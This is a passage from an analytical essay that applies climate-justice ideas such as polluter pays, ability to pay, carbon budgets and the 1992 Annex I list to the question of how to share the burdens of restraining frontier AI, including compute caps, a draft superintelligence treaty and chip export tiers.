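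AI also has a carbon footprint. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) proposes reviving common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to address the emissions of AI data centres, which are mostly in richer countries. These emissions create a real debt, but it belongs with other climate debts and would be just as large if AI were perfectly safe.

Companies racing to build more capable systems create a danger that is a closer counterpart to past emissions. They expose everyone to a risk most people never agreed to, and keep much of the profit. This looks like the unfair advantage in Shue's principle, but the risk is very hard to price. Scientists can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide, while expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 50%. If the catastrophe never comes, it is also unclear what the people at risk have lost.

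A weaker version of the polluter-pays principle may suit AI better. In the 1970s the OECD adopted one that covered only the future costs of pollution. Shue considers it much weaker than his own principle because it ignores past damage. With AI, however, most of the feared damage is still to come. Under a similar rule, developers would pay for outside testing, security and insurance before anything went wrong. This would protect poorer countries but give them no money.

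Rich countries sometimes reply that poorer ones also benefited from industrialisation, through new medicines and technology. Shue answers that poorer countries paid for most of those benefits, often by going into debt. His answer is less convincing for AI, because companies give away some AI products, including AlphaFold's predictions and open-weight models.

The leading companies also gained a head start before any limits existed. Unlike the early emitters, a Californian company that trained a model in 2023 did not use up anything that a Kenyan company needs today. The head start becomes unfair if a treaty protects it, for example by letting existing companies sell their models while barring newcomers from training similar ones. The existing companies would then earn more than they could in open competition. Governments could charge them a licence fee for this advantage without deciding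 whether anyone did wrong in 2023.

### Data, labour and minerals

The southern civil-society networks complain that AI companies exploit the South's workers and resources, and this complaint does not depend on any future catastrophe. Ray describes data flowing from poorer countries to a handful of technology companies, whose products then flow back. Yu (2025), in *The Intersection of Trade Policy, Climate Action, Climate Technology*, similarly describes how colonial powers extracted materials and labour and used cheap fossil fuels to industrialise first.

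The evidence is probably strongest for labour. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. An investigator could identify the workers, the contractor that hired them and the company that used the results, whereas nobody can trace the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide nearly as well. The company paid for the work, so the dispute is over whether the pay was fair and whether the workers received enough care for the distress the work caused. Even a generous settlement would be small compared with a frontier company's income, unless the workers were entitled to a share of the profits.

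A debt for minerals is harder to assign. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes mostly into batteries for cars, phones and laptops. A badly treated miner has a strong complaint, but AI companies are responsible for only a small part of the mistreatment.

The claim about data could favour rich countries. Companies train their models mostly on text in English and a few other languages, so if they paid authors by the word, much of the money would go to Americans and Europeans. Poorer countries have a better case where somebody deliberately collected data there, such as medical scans or recordings of a local language, and did not pay for it.

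These debts would be the same size if nobody restrained AI. They may justify payments to workers and communities, but they are a poor measure of what a country loses under a cap, because a country that supplied no data, labour or minerals could still lose a great deal.

### Developers who warned about their own products

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies then trained much more capable models. If one of those models caused such a disaster, its developer could not plead ignorance of the risk, as a mill owner in 1850 could have done with climate change. Developers often say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would continue. That might excuse taking the risk, but it also shows that they knew about it.

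However, the statement was about what might happen. It seems wrong to Caney to charge people who had reason to suspect harm as much as people who knew they were causing it, but he finds no obvious way to decide how much less they should pay.

Making developers liable because they had published warnings would also be a mistake. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. A rule that penalised published warnings would encourage AI companies to stress uncertainty in public too, even when their own researchers predicted harm. Courts could instead base liability on what a competent developer should have known, whether or not the developer in question had published a warning.

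### Should the company or the state pay?

Most arguments about climate debt treat states as the polluters. Caney points out that this needs a defence, because individuals, companies and international institutions also contribute to emissions. One practical defence is that nobody can track the emissions of billions of people.

Very few companies build frontier AI, so they are easier to hold responsible for harm than greenhouse gas emitters are. No one can trace a given rise in temperature to one power station, so polluters can only pay as a group, in proportion to their emissions. An AI disaster might have a single source, though responsibility would be harder to assign if someone outside the company had downloaded an open-weight model and altered it.

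The objection that those responsible are dead also has little force here, because most of the people who built the frontier companies are still alive. Caney also notes that a company can outlive the people who made its decisions. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the southern networks want a proposed UN treaty on corporate human rights abuses to cover AI. That would put some of the responsibility on companies.

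An AI company can go bankrupt, and none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Governments share the responsibility, since they decide which data centres and models to permit, and both the American and Chinese governments have made leadership in AI a national goal. Space law suggests one way to divide liability. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a rocket is liable for any damage it does on the ground, even if the rocket belongs to a private company. The state can then try to recover the money from the company.

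Making states pay would still miss some of those who benefit. Norway would not contribute, even though its national wealth fund owns shares in Nvidia, while an American taxpayer who had campaigned against AI would.

### Ability to pay needs no history

The ability-to-pay principle avoids most of these disputes. Caney observes that applying it to the costs of adapting to climate change requires knowing only what protection people need and who is best off. Caney also borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child lying face down in a puddle. A passer-by should pull the child out even if somebody else pushed the child in. By the same reasoning, governments could share the cost of AI testing institutes, inspections or help for poorer countries without first agreeing on who started the race, who gained from it or what a Kenyan data worker should have earned. They could also do this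 before any disaster happens.

Past harm can still affect how much a country pays. Caney would ask more of "dirty developers", whose wealth came from activities that endangered the climate, than of equally rich "clean" ones. Under an AI version of this principle, the United States might pay at a higher rate than Switzerland, which has no frontier AI company. McLaughlin, in a thesis on climate burdens, argues that ability to pay can also serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. This might work for AI too, since the countries with the leading companies are mostly rich, although China is much poorer per person than the United States.

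Ability to pay can help decide who should pay for AI restraint, but it cannot determine who has to stop development. Switzerland can fund an inspector in Malawi, but it cannot give up a training run that only an American company can carry out. Governments would also still have to agree on which AI systems are dangerous before they could know what to restrain. Caney accepts the same limit for climate change, where every principle for sharing the work of cutting emissions depends on knowing what causes the harm.

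Poorer governments might also deny that AI safety is a common project. Shue compares rich countries' environmental requests to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend somebody else's roof. The comparison fits superintelligence less well, because superintelligence could endanger the starving man too. Still, a health minister whose patients are dying of malaria has good reason to spend the budget on them first. Shue concludes that people who lack the essentials should not have to bear even the costs of their own cooperation. By that principle, the richer members of an AI treaty would pay for the inspections and reporting it required of the poorest.

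Diplomats would probably find ability to pay the easiest basis to agree on. An AI treaty based on past wrongs would have to name the United States and China as the main debtors, and the treaty could not work without them. In 1992 the United States refused to accept liability but cited its own wealth and expertise as reasons to lead. That is a precedent for wording it could sign in an AI treaty if a later administration dropped Trump's opposition to international AI rules.

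## Dividing a carbon budget, and whether AI risk can be divided the same way

Even if governments agreed that rich countries should pay for a climate agreement, they would still have to decide how much carbon dioxide each country may emit. India and some other developing countries want to divide the remaining emissions by population, after counting what each country has already emitted. This works only because there is a total to divide, so anyone who wants to divide AI development in the same way has to find a similar total.

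### Why warming depends on a total

The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, finds that warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate would have caused about 1.08°C of warming, close to the panel's estimate of 1.07°C for actual human-caused warming. The match is so close partly because warming from methane and cooling from sulphur pollution roughly cancelled out.

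The line is straight because several effects offset each other. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of new emissions, so more stays in the air. In the decades after a factory emits a tonne, the oceans keep absorbing some of that carbon, which reduces the warming, but they also absorb heat more slowly as they warm, which increases it. Scientists still disagree about why these effects balance so well, but climate models consistently show that they do.

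A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 causes about as much warming today as one emitted in 2000. Warming stops only when people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, and any limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions, known as the carbon budget.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (10 November 2026) gives the latest estimate of the remaining carbon budget. People can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C. They will emit about 43.3 billion in 2026, so the budget would last less than four years at the current rate. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that the 2026 total is a record, because emissions from fires and forest loss in south-east Asia outweighed a small fall in emissions from fossil fuels.

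Other scientists get a slightly different figure. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) estimates that the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 to 130 billion at the start of 2026. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget for an 83% chance at 30 billion. The estimate for an even chance was also 130 billion a year earlier. It didn't fall, even though people emitted 42 billion tonnes that year, because scientists found less warming than they had expected.

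The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). A higher temperature limit leaves a much larger carbon budget to divide. In its previous annual report, the Global Carbon Project put the budget for 2°C at 1,055 billion tonnes from January 2026, or about 25 years of emissions.

### Equal shares of past and future emissions

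If governments divided 150 billion tonnes equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 18 tonnes. The average American emits that much in a little over a year, and the average Indian in about nine years. Many poorer countries consider even this division unfair because it doesn't count what rich countries have already emitted.

The equal cumulative per-capita share includes the past. A country's remaining share is

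(its population ÷ world population) × (all past emissions + the remaining budget) − its own past emissions

Suppose a rich bloc of 1 billion people has emitted 1,000 units and a poor bloc of 4 billion has emitted 500. The remaining budget is 500 units. Past emissions and the remaining budget add up to 2,000 units, or 400 for every billion people. The rich bloc was entitled to 400 and has emitted 1,000, so its balance is minus 600. The poor bloc was entitled to 1,600 and has emitted 500, so its balance is plus 1,100.

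The poor bloc cannot use all of its balance, because only 500 units remain. Even if the rich bloc stopped emitting now, the poor bloc would be 600 units short, the amount the rich bloc overused. Supporters of the formula treat those 600 units as a claim for payment. If the rich bloc emits another 100 units before it stops, the claim rises to 700.

The rich bloc could also settle the debt by removing carbon dioxide from the air. A tonne removed lowers the concentration by about as much as a tonne emitted raises it. But the Global Carbon Project calculates that methods newer than tree planting remove less carbon dioxide in a year than the world's fossil emissions add in 30 minutes. For now, the bloc would have to pay most of the debt in money. A study reported by Energy Monitor, a trade news site, put what high-emitting countries owe at $192 trillion.

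Other rules give very different results. Under equal yearly shares, everyone may emit the same amount from now on and nobody counts the past. Under a rule known as grandfathering, each country gets a share of the remaining budget in proportion to its current emissions. If the rich bloc now produces 60% of the world's emissions, the three rules divide the 500 units like this:

| Rule | Rich bloc | Poor bloc |
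|---|---|---|
| Equal cumulative per-capita share | −600 | 1,100 |
| Equal yearly share per person | 100 | 400 |
| Share based on current emissions | 300 | 200 |

Grandfathering gives the largest share to whoever pollutes the most, and it would leave a person in the poor bloc with a sixth of what a person in the rich bloc gets. Its defenders argue that households and factories cannot change overnight. Van Soest, Hof and colleagues compared these and several other rules in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*. They found that for developed countries, every rule except grandfathering was stricter than cutting emissions wherever it cost least. A climate plan that looks neutral because it minimises cost therefore requires less of rich countries than most ideas of fairness would.

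### Would fair shares let poorer countries grow?

*Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026) tested the cumulative formula on 162 countries. It estimated how much carbon dioxide each developing country would emit if it reached the average income of today's advanced economies by 2050, and compared this with the country's fair share.

Unlike the simple formula, theirs uses each year's population, so Nigeria gets no credit in 1900 for people born a century later. It also discounts past emissions by 2% a year, so a tonne emitted a century ago counts for only about a seventh of a tonne emitted now. One of their reasons is that old carbon dioxide has had time to leave the air. But an old tonne still causes about as much warming as a recent one, so the discount probably counts too little of what early industrialisers such as Britain emitted.

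Even with the discount, most advanced economies have large negative balances. Low- and middle-income countries mostly have positive ones, but growth uses them up quickly. In advanced economies, a 1% rise in income per person came with a rise in emissions of almost 0.9% in 1950, but less than 0.4% by 2022. In most other groups of countries the link has grown stronger, probably because these countries are building factories and roads.

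The results depend on how poor a country is now. Every low-income country in the study could reach the target income within its share. Many middle-income countries in Africa, South America and Central and South Asia could too, but a large number in East Asia, Eastern Europe and the Middle East could not. India is one of several countries whose prospects depend heavily on whether they get the cleaner technology of advanced economies.

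Worldwide, the shares fall far short of covering growth. Countries with more than they need would have about 180 billion tonnes to spare, while the others would be short by 1,073 billion tonnes, so the spare shares would cover 17% of the gap. If every country instantly adopted the technology of advanced economies, the figure would rise to 38%. Hale and colleagues call that scenario implausible and use it only to show how much technology could help. With a limit of 2°C, the spare shares would cover 82% of the gap with current technology and 157% if every country adopted that of advanced economies.

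These calculations use a budget of 500 billion tonnes from 2020, and much less remains now. The income target is also very ambitious, since a country with an income of $1,000 per person would have to grow by more than 14% a year until 2050, faster than China's average even in its boom decades. But lowering the target to about $30,000 per person raises the coverage only from 17% to 22%. Cheap solar power could make a bigger difference, because the study's estimates are based on how countries grew between 1950 and 2022, before most of Pakistan's solar panels arrived.

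The World Economic Forum's earlier study *Can higher ambition in developed countries create ‘carbon space’ for others?* (2023) similarly found that rich countries could not make enough room for Africa and South Asia to use their fair shares, even by cutting emissions as fast as they could. Other developing countries would also have to give up part of their own claims. A fair division can therefore show who owes what, even when too little of the carbon budget is left for every country to use its share.

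### Dividing compute

Compute looks like the closest AI equivalent to carbon, because engineers can estimate how many calculations went into training a model. They count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty with specific limits on training:

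- above 10²⁴ FLOP, no one may train a model
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring
- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities, twice the number Scher had suggested in his talk a few months earlier. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two to five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, depending on how efficiently they ran.

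Some companies had already trained models with more compute than the draft's ceiling would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, used about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used about five times the limit.

These are limits on single training runs, and no one has proposed dividing a world total by population. If governments divided a total of 10²⁶ FLOP a year this way, India, with about 18% of the world's people, could train a model using 18 times the compute the ceiling allows. Malawi's share would be about a quarter of the ceiling. Equal shares per person would thus give large countries the right to train dangerous models, while small countries would get too little compute to threaten anyone.

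Governments could lower the total until no country's share exceeded the ceiling. To keep India's share within it, the world total could be no more than about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But several countries could then pool their shares and train a larger model together. Pooling carbon shares does no harm, because ten small power stations emit as much as one large station burning the same amount of coal. With AI, the largest training run matters more than the total compute used. A hundred models trained with 10²² FLOP each use as much compute as one model trained with 10²⁴, but none of them would be nearly as capable.

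Compute also has no equivalent of past emissions to subtract, because the same chips can run another job the next day. The most important half of the carbon formula therefore does not apply to compute.

### A limit that nobody can calculate

Climate scientists can estimate how much warming another 1,000 billion tonnes will cause, even if the range is wide. AI researchers have no similar estimate of how much training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues admit this, and chose a low ceiling because they think setting it too high could be fatal. Someone who thought extinction unlikely could use the same uncertainty to argue for a much higher ceiling.

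A model's capability also depends on more than training compute, since companies can get better answers from an existing model by running it longer on each question. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap on training compute. According to the estimate the draft uses, the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third every year. After five years under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. To keep the permitted ability the same, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a level that now requires no permission. The limit of 16 chips would likewise have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

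Progress can also come in jumps. One study that Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips. If research continued, regulators might eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it wrong.

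Efficiency makes a carbon cap easier to live with, because a country that learns to make steel with less coal can produce more within the same budget. But it makes a compute cap harder to maintain, because better algorithms let a reckless developer, as well as a hospital, do more with the same chips.

Someone has to decide when to tighten the cap on compute. In Aguirre's book *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency could lower its compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, unless an executive council objected. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China. A university in Dhaka could find that chips it bought legally now needed a permit, and Bangladesh would have had no vote on the change. This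 would be hard to defend to governments that already complain about having to follow other countries' standards.

Small shares can still be useful. Sixteen H100s can run a medium-sized open-weight model and answer hundreds of thousands of questions a day, enough to serve many hospitals or a large university. Monitored facilities could use far more chips for permitted work. A poorer country could therefore accept a share much too small for frontier training and still give its nurses and teachers an AI assistant. This would be much better than a carbon share too small for industry, because a country can download a model trained elsewhere but has to build its own steelworks.

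Small shares are less safe if many owners can combine their chips. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the training ceiling in one to three weeks if they worked as well as a single data centre. Internet connections are currently too slow for that, but engineers are improving methods of training across distant sites. A treaty that relied on small shares would have to include monitoring for owners who combine their chips.

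### When one country can undo the work of the others

Whether poorer countries can be exempt depends on how each country's actions affect the result. The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems this way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some, like deflecting an asteroid, require sufficient effort from only one country or a small group. Others, like slowing climate change, depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. In a weakest-link problem, such as eradicating smallpox, the result depends on the country that does least. In problems of mutual restraint, states have to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and in coordination problems, they mainly need to choose the same standard.

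Warming depends on total emissions, so a climate agreement can work even if some countries are exempt. If Malawi burns more coal, warming increases slightly, and other countries can make up for it by cutting a little more. The Kyoto Protocol's exemptions were a problem only because the exempt countries were large.

A ban on superintelligence depends on mutual restraint, and a single country that kept building could defeat it, which is why the drafters want it to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

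A simple formula shows how this differs from a sum. If each of *n* independent projects has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each project carries an illustrative 10% risk, two projects together carry 19% and twenty carry 88%. If governments stop ten of the twenty, the risk falls only to 65%. Halving the number of projects therefore removes about a quarter of the risk, whereas halving the world's emissions would halve the warming those emissions add. Each further project stopped removes more risk than the one before, and stopping the last one removes ten percentage points.

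A country that can't build a dangerous system adds nothing to *n*, so exempting Malawi from a ban on frontier training would neither raise the risk nor help Malawi. Exempting a country with enough chips and skilled researchers could undo the agreement, because of what that country might build and because others might refuse to stop while it carried on. So the countries that would benefit from an exemption are the ones it would be dangerous to exempt. In climate politics, exempting a poor country could help it while doing fairly little harm to everyone else.

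Capability can also change after a treaty is signed. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year and spread freely, a country with a hundredth of the compute needed for a dangerous model would have enough in just over four years, without buying another chip. An exemption that was safe when governments signed it could become unsafe before anyone noticed. It would need an expiry date or a capability test, and the test would have to measure chips and expertise, since income per person is a poor measure of either.

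The case for including every country is weaker if members can keep non-members from becoming able to build the system. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, argues that an agreement could work without every country. Its members would control the supply of advanced chips, which a country outside could not easily replace, and existing chips would wear out. The team still wants everyone to join, partly because members have to spend money watching each country outside. A ban can therefore work without every government's signature, as long as it reaches every place where someone could build the system.

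That distinction may not reassure poorer countries. If others let a country stay outside only because they deny it chips and threaten to disable its data centres, it bears the treaty's burdens without any say in it. The draft makes joining more attractive by offering members access to shared computing facilities and lower-income countries help with the costs. But a government that joins mainly to avoid punishment has not received the kind of exemption the Kyoto Protocol gave.

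### Data centres that move

Exemptions create another problem when companies can move. In climate policy this is called carbon leakage. If a rich country charges its cement makers for their emissions, some companies may build their next plant in a country without the charge. Leakage can also happen without anyone moving. When rich countries buy less coal, its price falls, and people elsewhere may burn more.

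Leakage usually undoes only part of a climate policy's benefit. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and others emit 20 tonnes more as a result, global emissions still fall by 80 tonnes. With AI, leakage could undo the whole benefit of a restriction. If a company cancels a dangerous training run in California and carries it out in an exempt country, the danger is as great as before, and officials there may know less about how to supervise it.

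Moving AI work can be easier than moving a cement plant, because a company can rent chips and have its engineers operate them from another continent. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The servers contained Nvidia chips that American rules kept their employer from obtaining in China, and the engineers planned to take the results home.

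A frontier training run is harder to move in this way because a site with enough chips and electricity takes years to build. Few low-income countries could supply the power even if a foreign company paid for everything. The most likely havens are countries such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, which have cheap energy, good connections and governments that want the investment.

Host countries would be strongly tempted to accept. A data centre brings construction work, tax revenue and perhaps better power lines, while the risk from AI models trained there falls on the whole world. Poorer countries faced a similar temptation with polluting factories, but people living near a factory breathed the smoke and could object to it.

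Treaty drafters could reduce leakage by applying the rules to companies and people as well as territory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants members to forbid their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue the work could face arrest. The team also wants members to refuse AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that careless companies there cannot undercut careful ones.

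Rules of this kind would also allow a narrower exemption. A treaty could let a Kenyan university train a medium-sized model without the usual fees or paperwork, but apply the full rules to a foreign company that rented a data centre in Kenya. The exemption would then help the people it was meant for. Climate negotiators never agreed on an exemption this precise. The Kyoto exemption covered everything inside a developing country's borders, including factories that made goods for rich countries.

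### Is AI risk partly a sum?

The weakest-link argument assumes that a single project could be catastrophic and that its risk is fairly large. If the risk per project is very small, the total risk is almost the sum of the individual risks. At 0.1% per project, two projects carry a risk of about 0.2% and twenty about 2%, so each project adds nearly the same amount, as each tonne of carbon dioxide does. People who think each project is only slightly dangerous could therefore accept less restraint in one country in exchange for more in another, but those who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal need every project to stop.

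The formula also assumes that the projects are independent, and they may not be. If every company uses the same methods, the projects may be either all safe or all dangerous, and twenty would then carry little more risk than one. But competition could make each project more dangerous, because a company with nineteen rivals has less time for testing. The number of projects would then matter more than it does in the formula.

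Many lesser harms clearly add up. Twice as many criminals with capable models can commit roughly twice as much fraud, and routine cyberattacks and some job losses may grow the same way. No single user decides the outcome, so governments could allow small users more freedom without defeating the purpose of a limit. Even for superintelligence, Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which grows as countries add to it.

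Knowledge accumulates too. Each published improvement in algorithms lowers the compute needed for every later project, and the knowledge remains available, whereas carbon dioxide is gradually removed from the air. The leading laboratories resemble the early industrialisers in this respect, since their discoveries have made dangerous systems cheaper for everyone to build. But the same discoveries also made the small models in clinics cheaper. Nobody can divide a remaining budget of knowledge either, because one more idea might make no difference or might be decisive.

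If AI risk is partly a sum and partly a weakest-link problem, one rule will not suit both parts. The same ceiling on dangerous training could apply to every country, rich or poor, while governments divided the permitted uses below it more generously. For those uses, the members of an agreement could, for example, reserve some of the time on their monitored chips and share it by population. India would get about 18% of the reserved hours for its hospitals, universities and companies, but neither India nor the United States would get the right to train a model above the ceiling.

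## Sorting countries into groups: the 1992 climate list and tiers for AI

An AI agreement that offered some countries extra chip time, lighter paperwork or help with costs would need a way to decide which ones qualified. The 1992 climate convention used a list of named countries, and governments argued for more than twenty years about which ones belonged on it.

### How governments drew up Annex I

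The UNFCCC's *Annex I* names 35 countries and the European Economic Community. Negotiators took the 24 members of the OECD, then a club of mostly rich market economies, and added 11 countries from the former Soviet bloc, without measuring income or emissions. Countries on the list were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, though the former Soviet-bloc countries could pick a different base year. Only the OECD members, also listed in Annex II, had to provide money and technology. Countries on neither list mainly had to report, and the least developed could send their first report whenever they chose.

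Sorting countries by OECD membership produced some strange results. Dingwerth (2023), in *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, gives the example of Turkey, an OECD member since 1961. Because Turkey was on both lists, it would have had to help pay for Saudi Arabia, where income per person was about twice as high. Israel, Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were never on Annex I. When South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s, the European Union wanted them to take on commitments, but both insisted that joining did not change their duties under the convention.

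Critics of the list usually point to the omission of China. According to Global Carbon Project data, China produced about 12% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 1992 and about 6% of all such emissions up to then. Its annual share has since grown to nearly a third, and its cumulative share to about 15%. The average person in China emitted about a ninth as much as the average American in 1992, and emits more than half as much today.

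### Why the list barely changed

Any member can propose a change to Annex I. UNFCCC's *Proposals to amend the lists in annexes I and II* explains that governments must first try for consensus, and that a three-quarters majority can decide only if that fails. A member that objects in writing within six months is not bound by the result. The convention also provided for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but allowed changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned". In practice, nobody could add China or Qatar to Annex I against its will.

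Governments have added only Croatia, Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and Slovenia to Annex I, apart from replacing Czechoslovakia with its two successors. Turkey asked to leave both Annex I and Annex II, and some countries objected to the precedent this would set. In 2001, the other governments agreed to remove Turkey from Annex II but kept it on Annex I, while recognising its "special circumstances". Turkey was still asking to leave Annex I after 2015.

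Even countries that wanted to join Annex I had trouble doing so. Kazakhstan asked to join in 1999, but governments could not agree to admit it. It then used a different article of the climate convention to declare that it would accept the same commitments, which made it an Annex I country for the purposes of the Kyoto Protocol. *The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) attributes such difficulties to onerous procedures, contentious politics and concern for the environment. The environmental concern was reasonable, because a country whose industry had collapsed after 1990 could accept an easy target and sell its unused emission allowances to others, who would then emit more.

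### From Berlin to Kyoto

By 1995 most governments thought the promises of 1992 were too weak. At their first conference under the convention, in Berlin, they agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries and to add no new commitments for other countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a record of UN environmental talks. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, became known as the firewall. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* recounts that developing countries refused targets of their own, citing past responsibility, poverty and ability to pay.

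The U.S. Senate responded in July 1997, before the protocol was finished, by passing a resolution from Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel by 95 votes to 0, according to its *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised against signing any agreement that limited Annex I emissions unless it also gave developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" theirs in the same period. It did not require equal cuts, so a promise by China to slow the growth of its emissions by a certain date might have been enough.

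But the resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, whatever other countries did, so senators could have rejected even a treaty that set targets for China. The resolution did not bind the president, but no senator had voted against it, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate.

Five months later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol with targets for Annex I countries only. Together the targets required a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but they varied by country. The European Community accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia only had to avoid an increase, while Australia could emit 8% more and Iceland 10% more. Iceland then argued that a single new factory could push a small economy over its limit, and in 2001 it won permission to exclude up to 1.6 million tonnes a year from its total.

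The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators, which the White House published as *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001). His main complaint was that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India. That figure matches the exempt countries' share of the world's population, but they then produced less than half of its carbon dioxide. In *Look who's talking!*, the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, replied that China and India contributed insignificantly to emissions. That was a fair description of the average Indian's emissions, but China was already the world's second-largest emitter.

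### Pledges that each country sets itself

The exemptions became harder to defend as Brazil, China and India grew. Canada, Japan and Russia refused a second round of Kyoto targets, partly because the United States was absent and partly because the big developing countries were emitting so much more. At Copenhagen in 2009, China and India made their first voluntary pledges. Maljean-Dubois (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, traces the next step to the 2010 Cancún agreements, which let countries largely decide for themselves how much they would do. In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new deal "applicable to all parties", in a decision that did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR).

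The result was the Paris Agreement of 2015, which restored the principle but dropped the list as the main dividing line. Every country now has to set a target, update it and make it more ambitious over time, while developed countries "should" continue to take the lead. Dingwerth argues that this was less of a break than it looks, because governments were already used to treating countries individually after the cases of Turkey and Iceland and the separate Kyoto targets. Once Australia had its own target, it was hard to explain why Singapore and Botswana should have the same duties.

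Many northern negotiators concluded that the fixed list had broken the climate regime, because it gave the fastest-growing emitters a reason to keep things as they were and gave American opponents an argument that voters could easily understand. The history supports the complaint about growing emitters better than the claim that the exemptions alone kept the United States out. The European Union accepted the same exemptions as fair for the first round, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, although that agreement has no firewall.

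Many southern negotiators saw the list as their only real protection. It settled in writing who had to act first, at a time when most rich countries had done little of what they had promised. It also made failure easier to identify, because anyone could check whether Canada had met its Kyoto target, whereas governments can argue endlessly over whether a self-chosen pledge is adequate. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others therefore resisted every attempt to weaken the division. They were right that without it rich countries could shift some of the burden onto poorer ones. But the list protected Qatar as well as Malawi, and no country could lose its protection without agreeing to it. The poorest countries therefore had to defend an exemption that also covered some of the richest people in the world.

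### Three tiers for AI chips

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration published a list for AI. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended American controls on chip sales, which until then had aimed mainly at China, to nearly the whole world. It had three tiers:

- the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, could buy advanced chips with few limits
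- about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, could buy almost none
- everyone else, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, could buy a limited number

Each country in the middle tier was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips in total up to the end of 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double this limit. A trusted company based in the middle tier could apply for its own allowance of up to about 320,000 chips, and American cloud companies could build there if they kept most of their computing power in allied countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the country's limit, so it would hardly have affected most universities and hospitals.

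The basic limit of 50,000 chips per country took no account of population. Iceland would have had one chip for every eight people, and India one for every 29,000. In Nigeria, 50,000 chips would have cost roughly $1.5 billion, far more than anyone there was likely to spend. The limit mattered most to countries with the money and plans to buy more, such as the United Arab Emirates and India. In 2024 the American company xAI installed 100,000 of these chips, twice the limit, at a single site.

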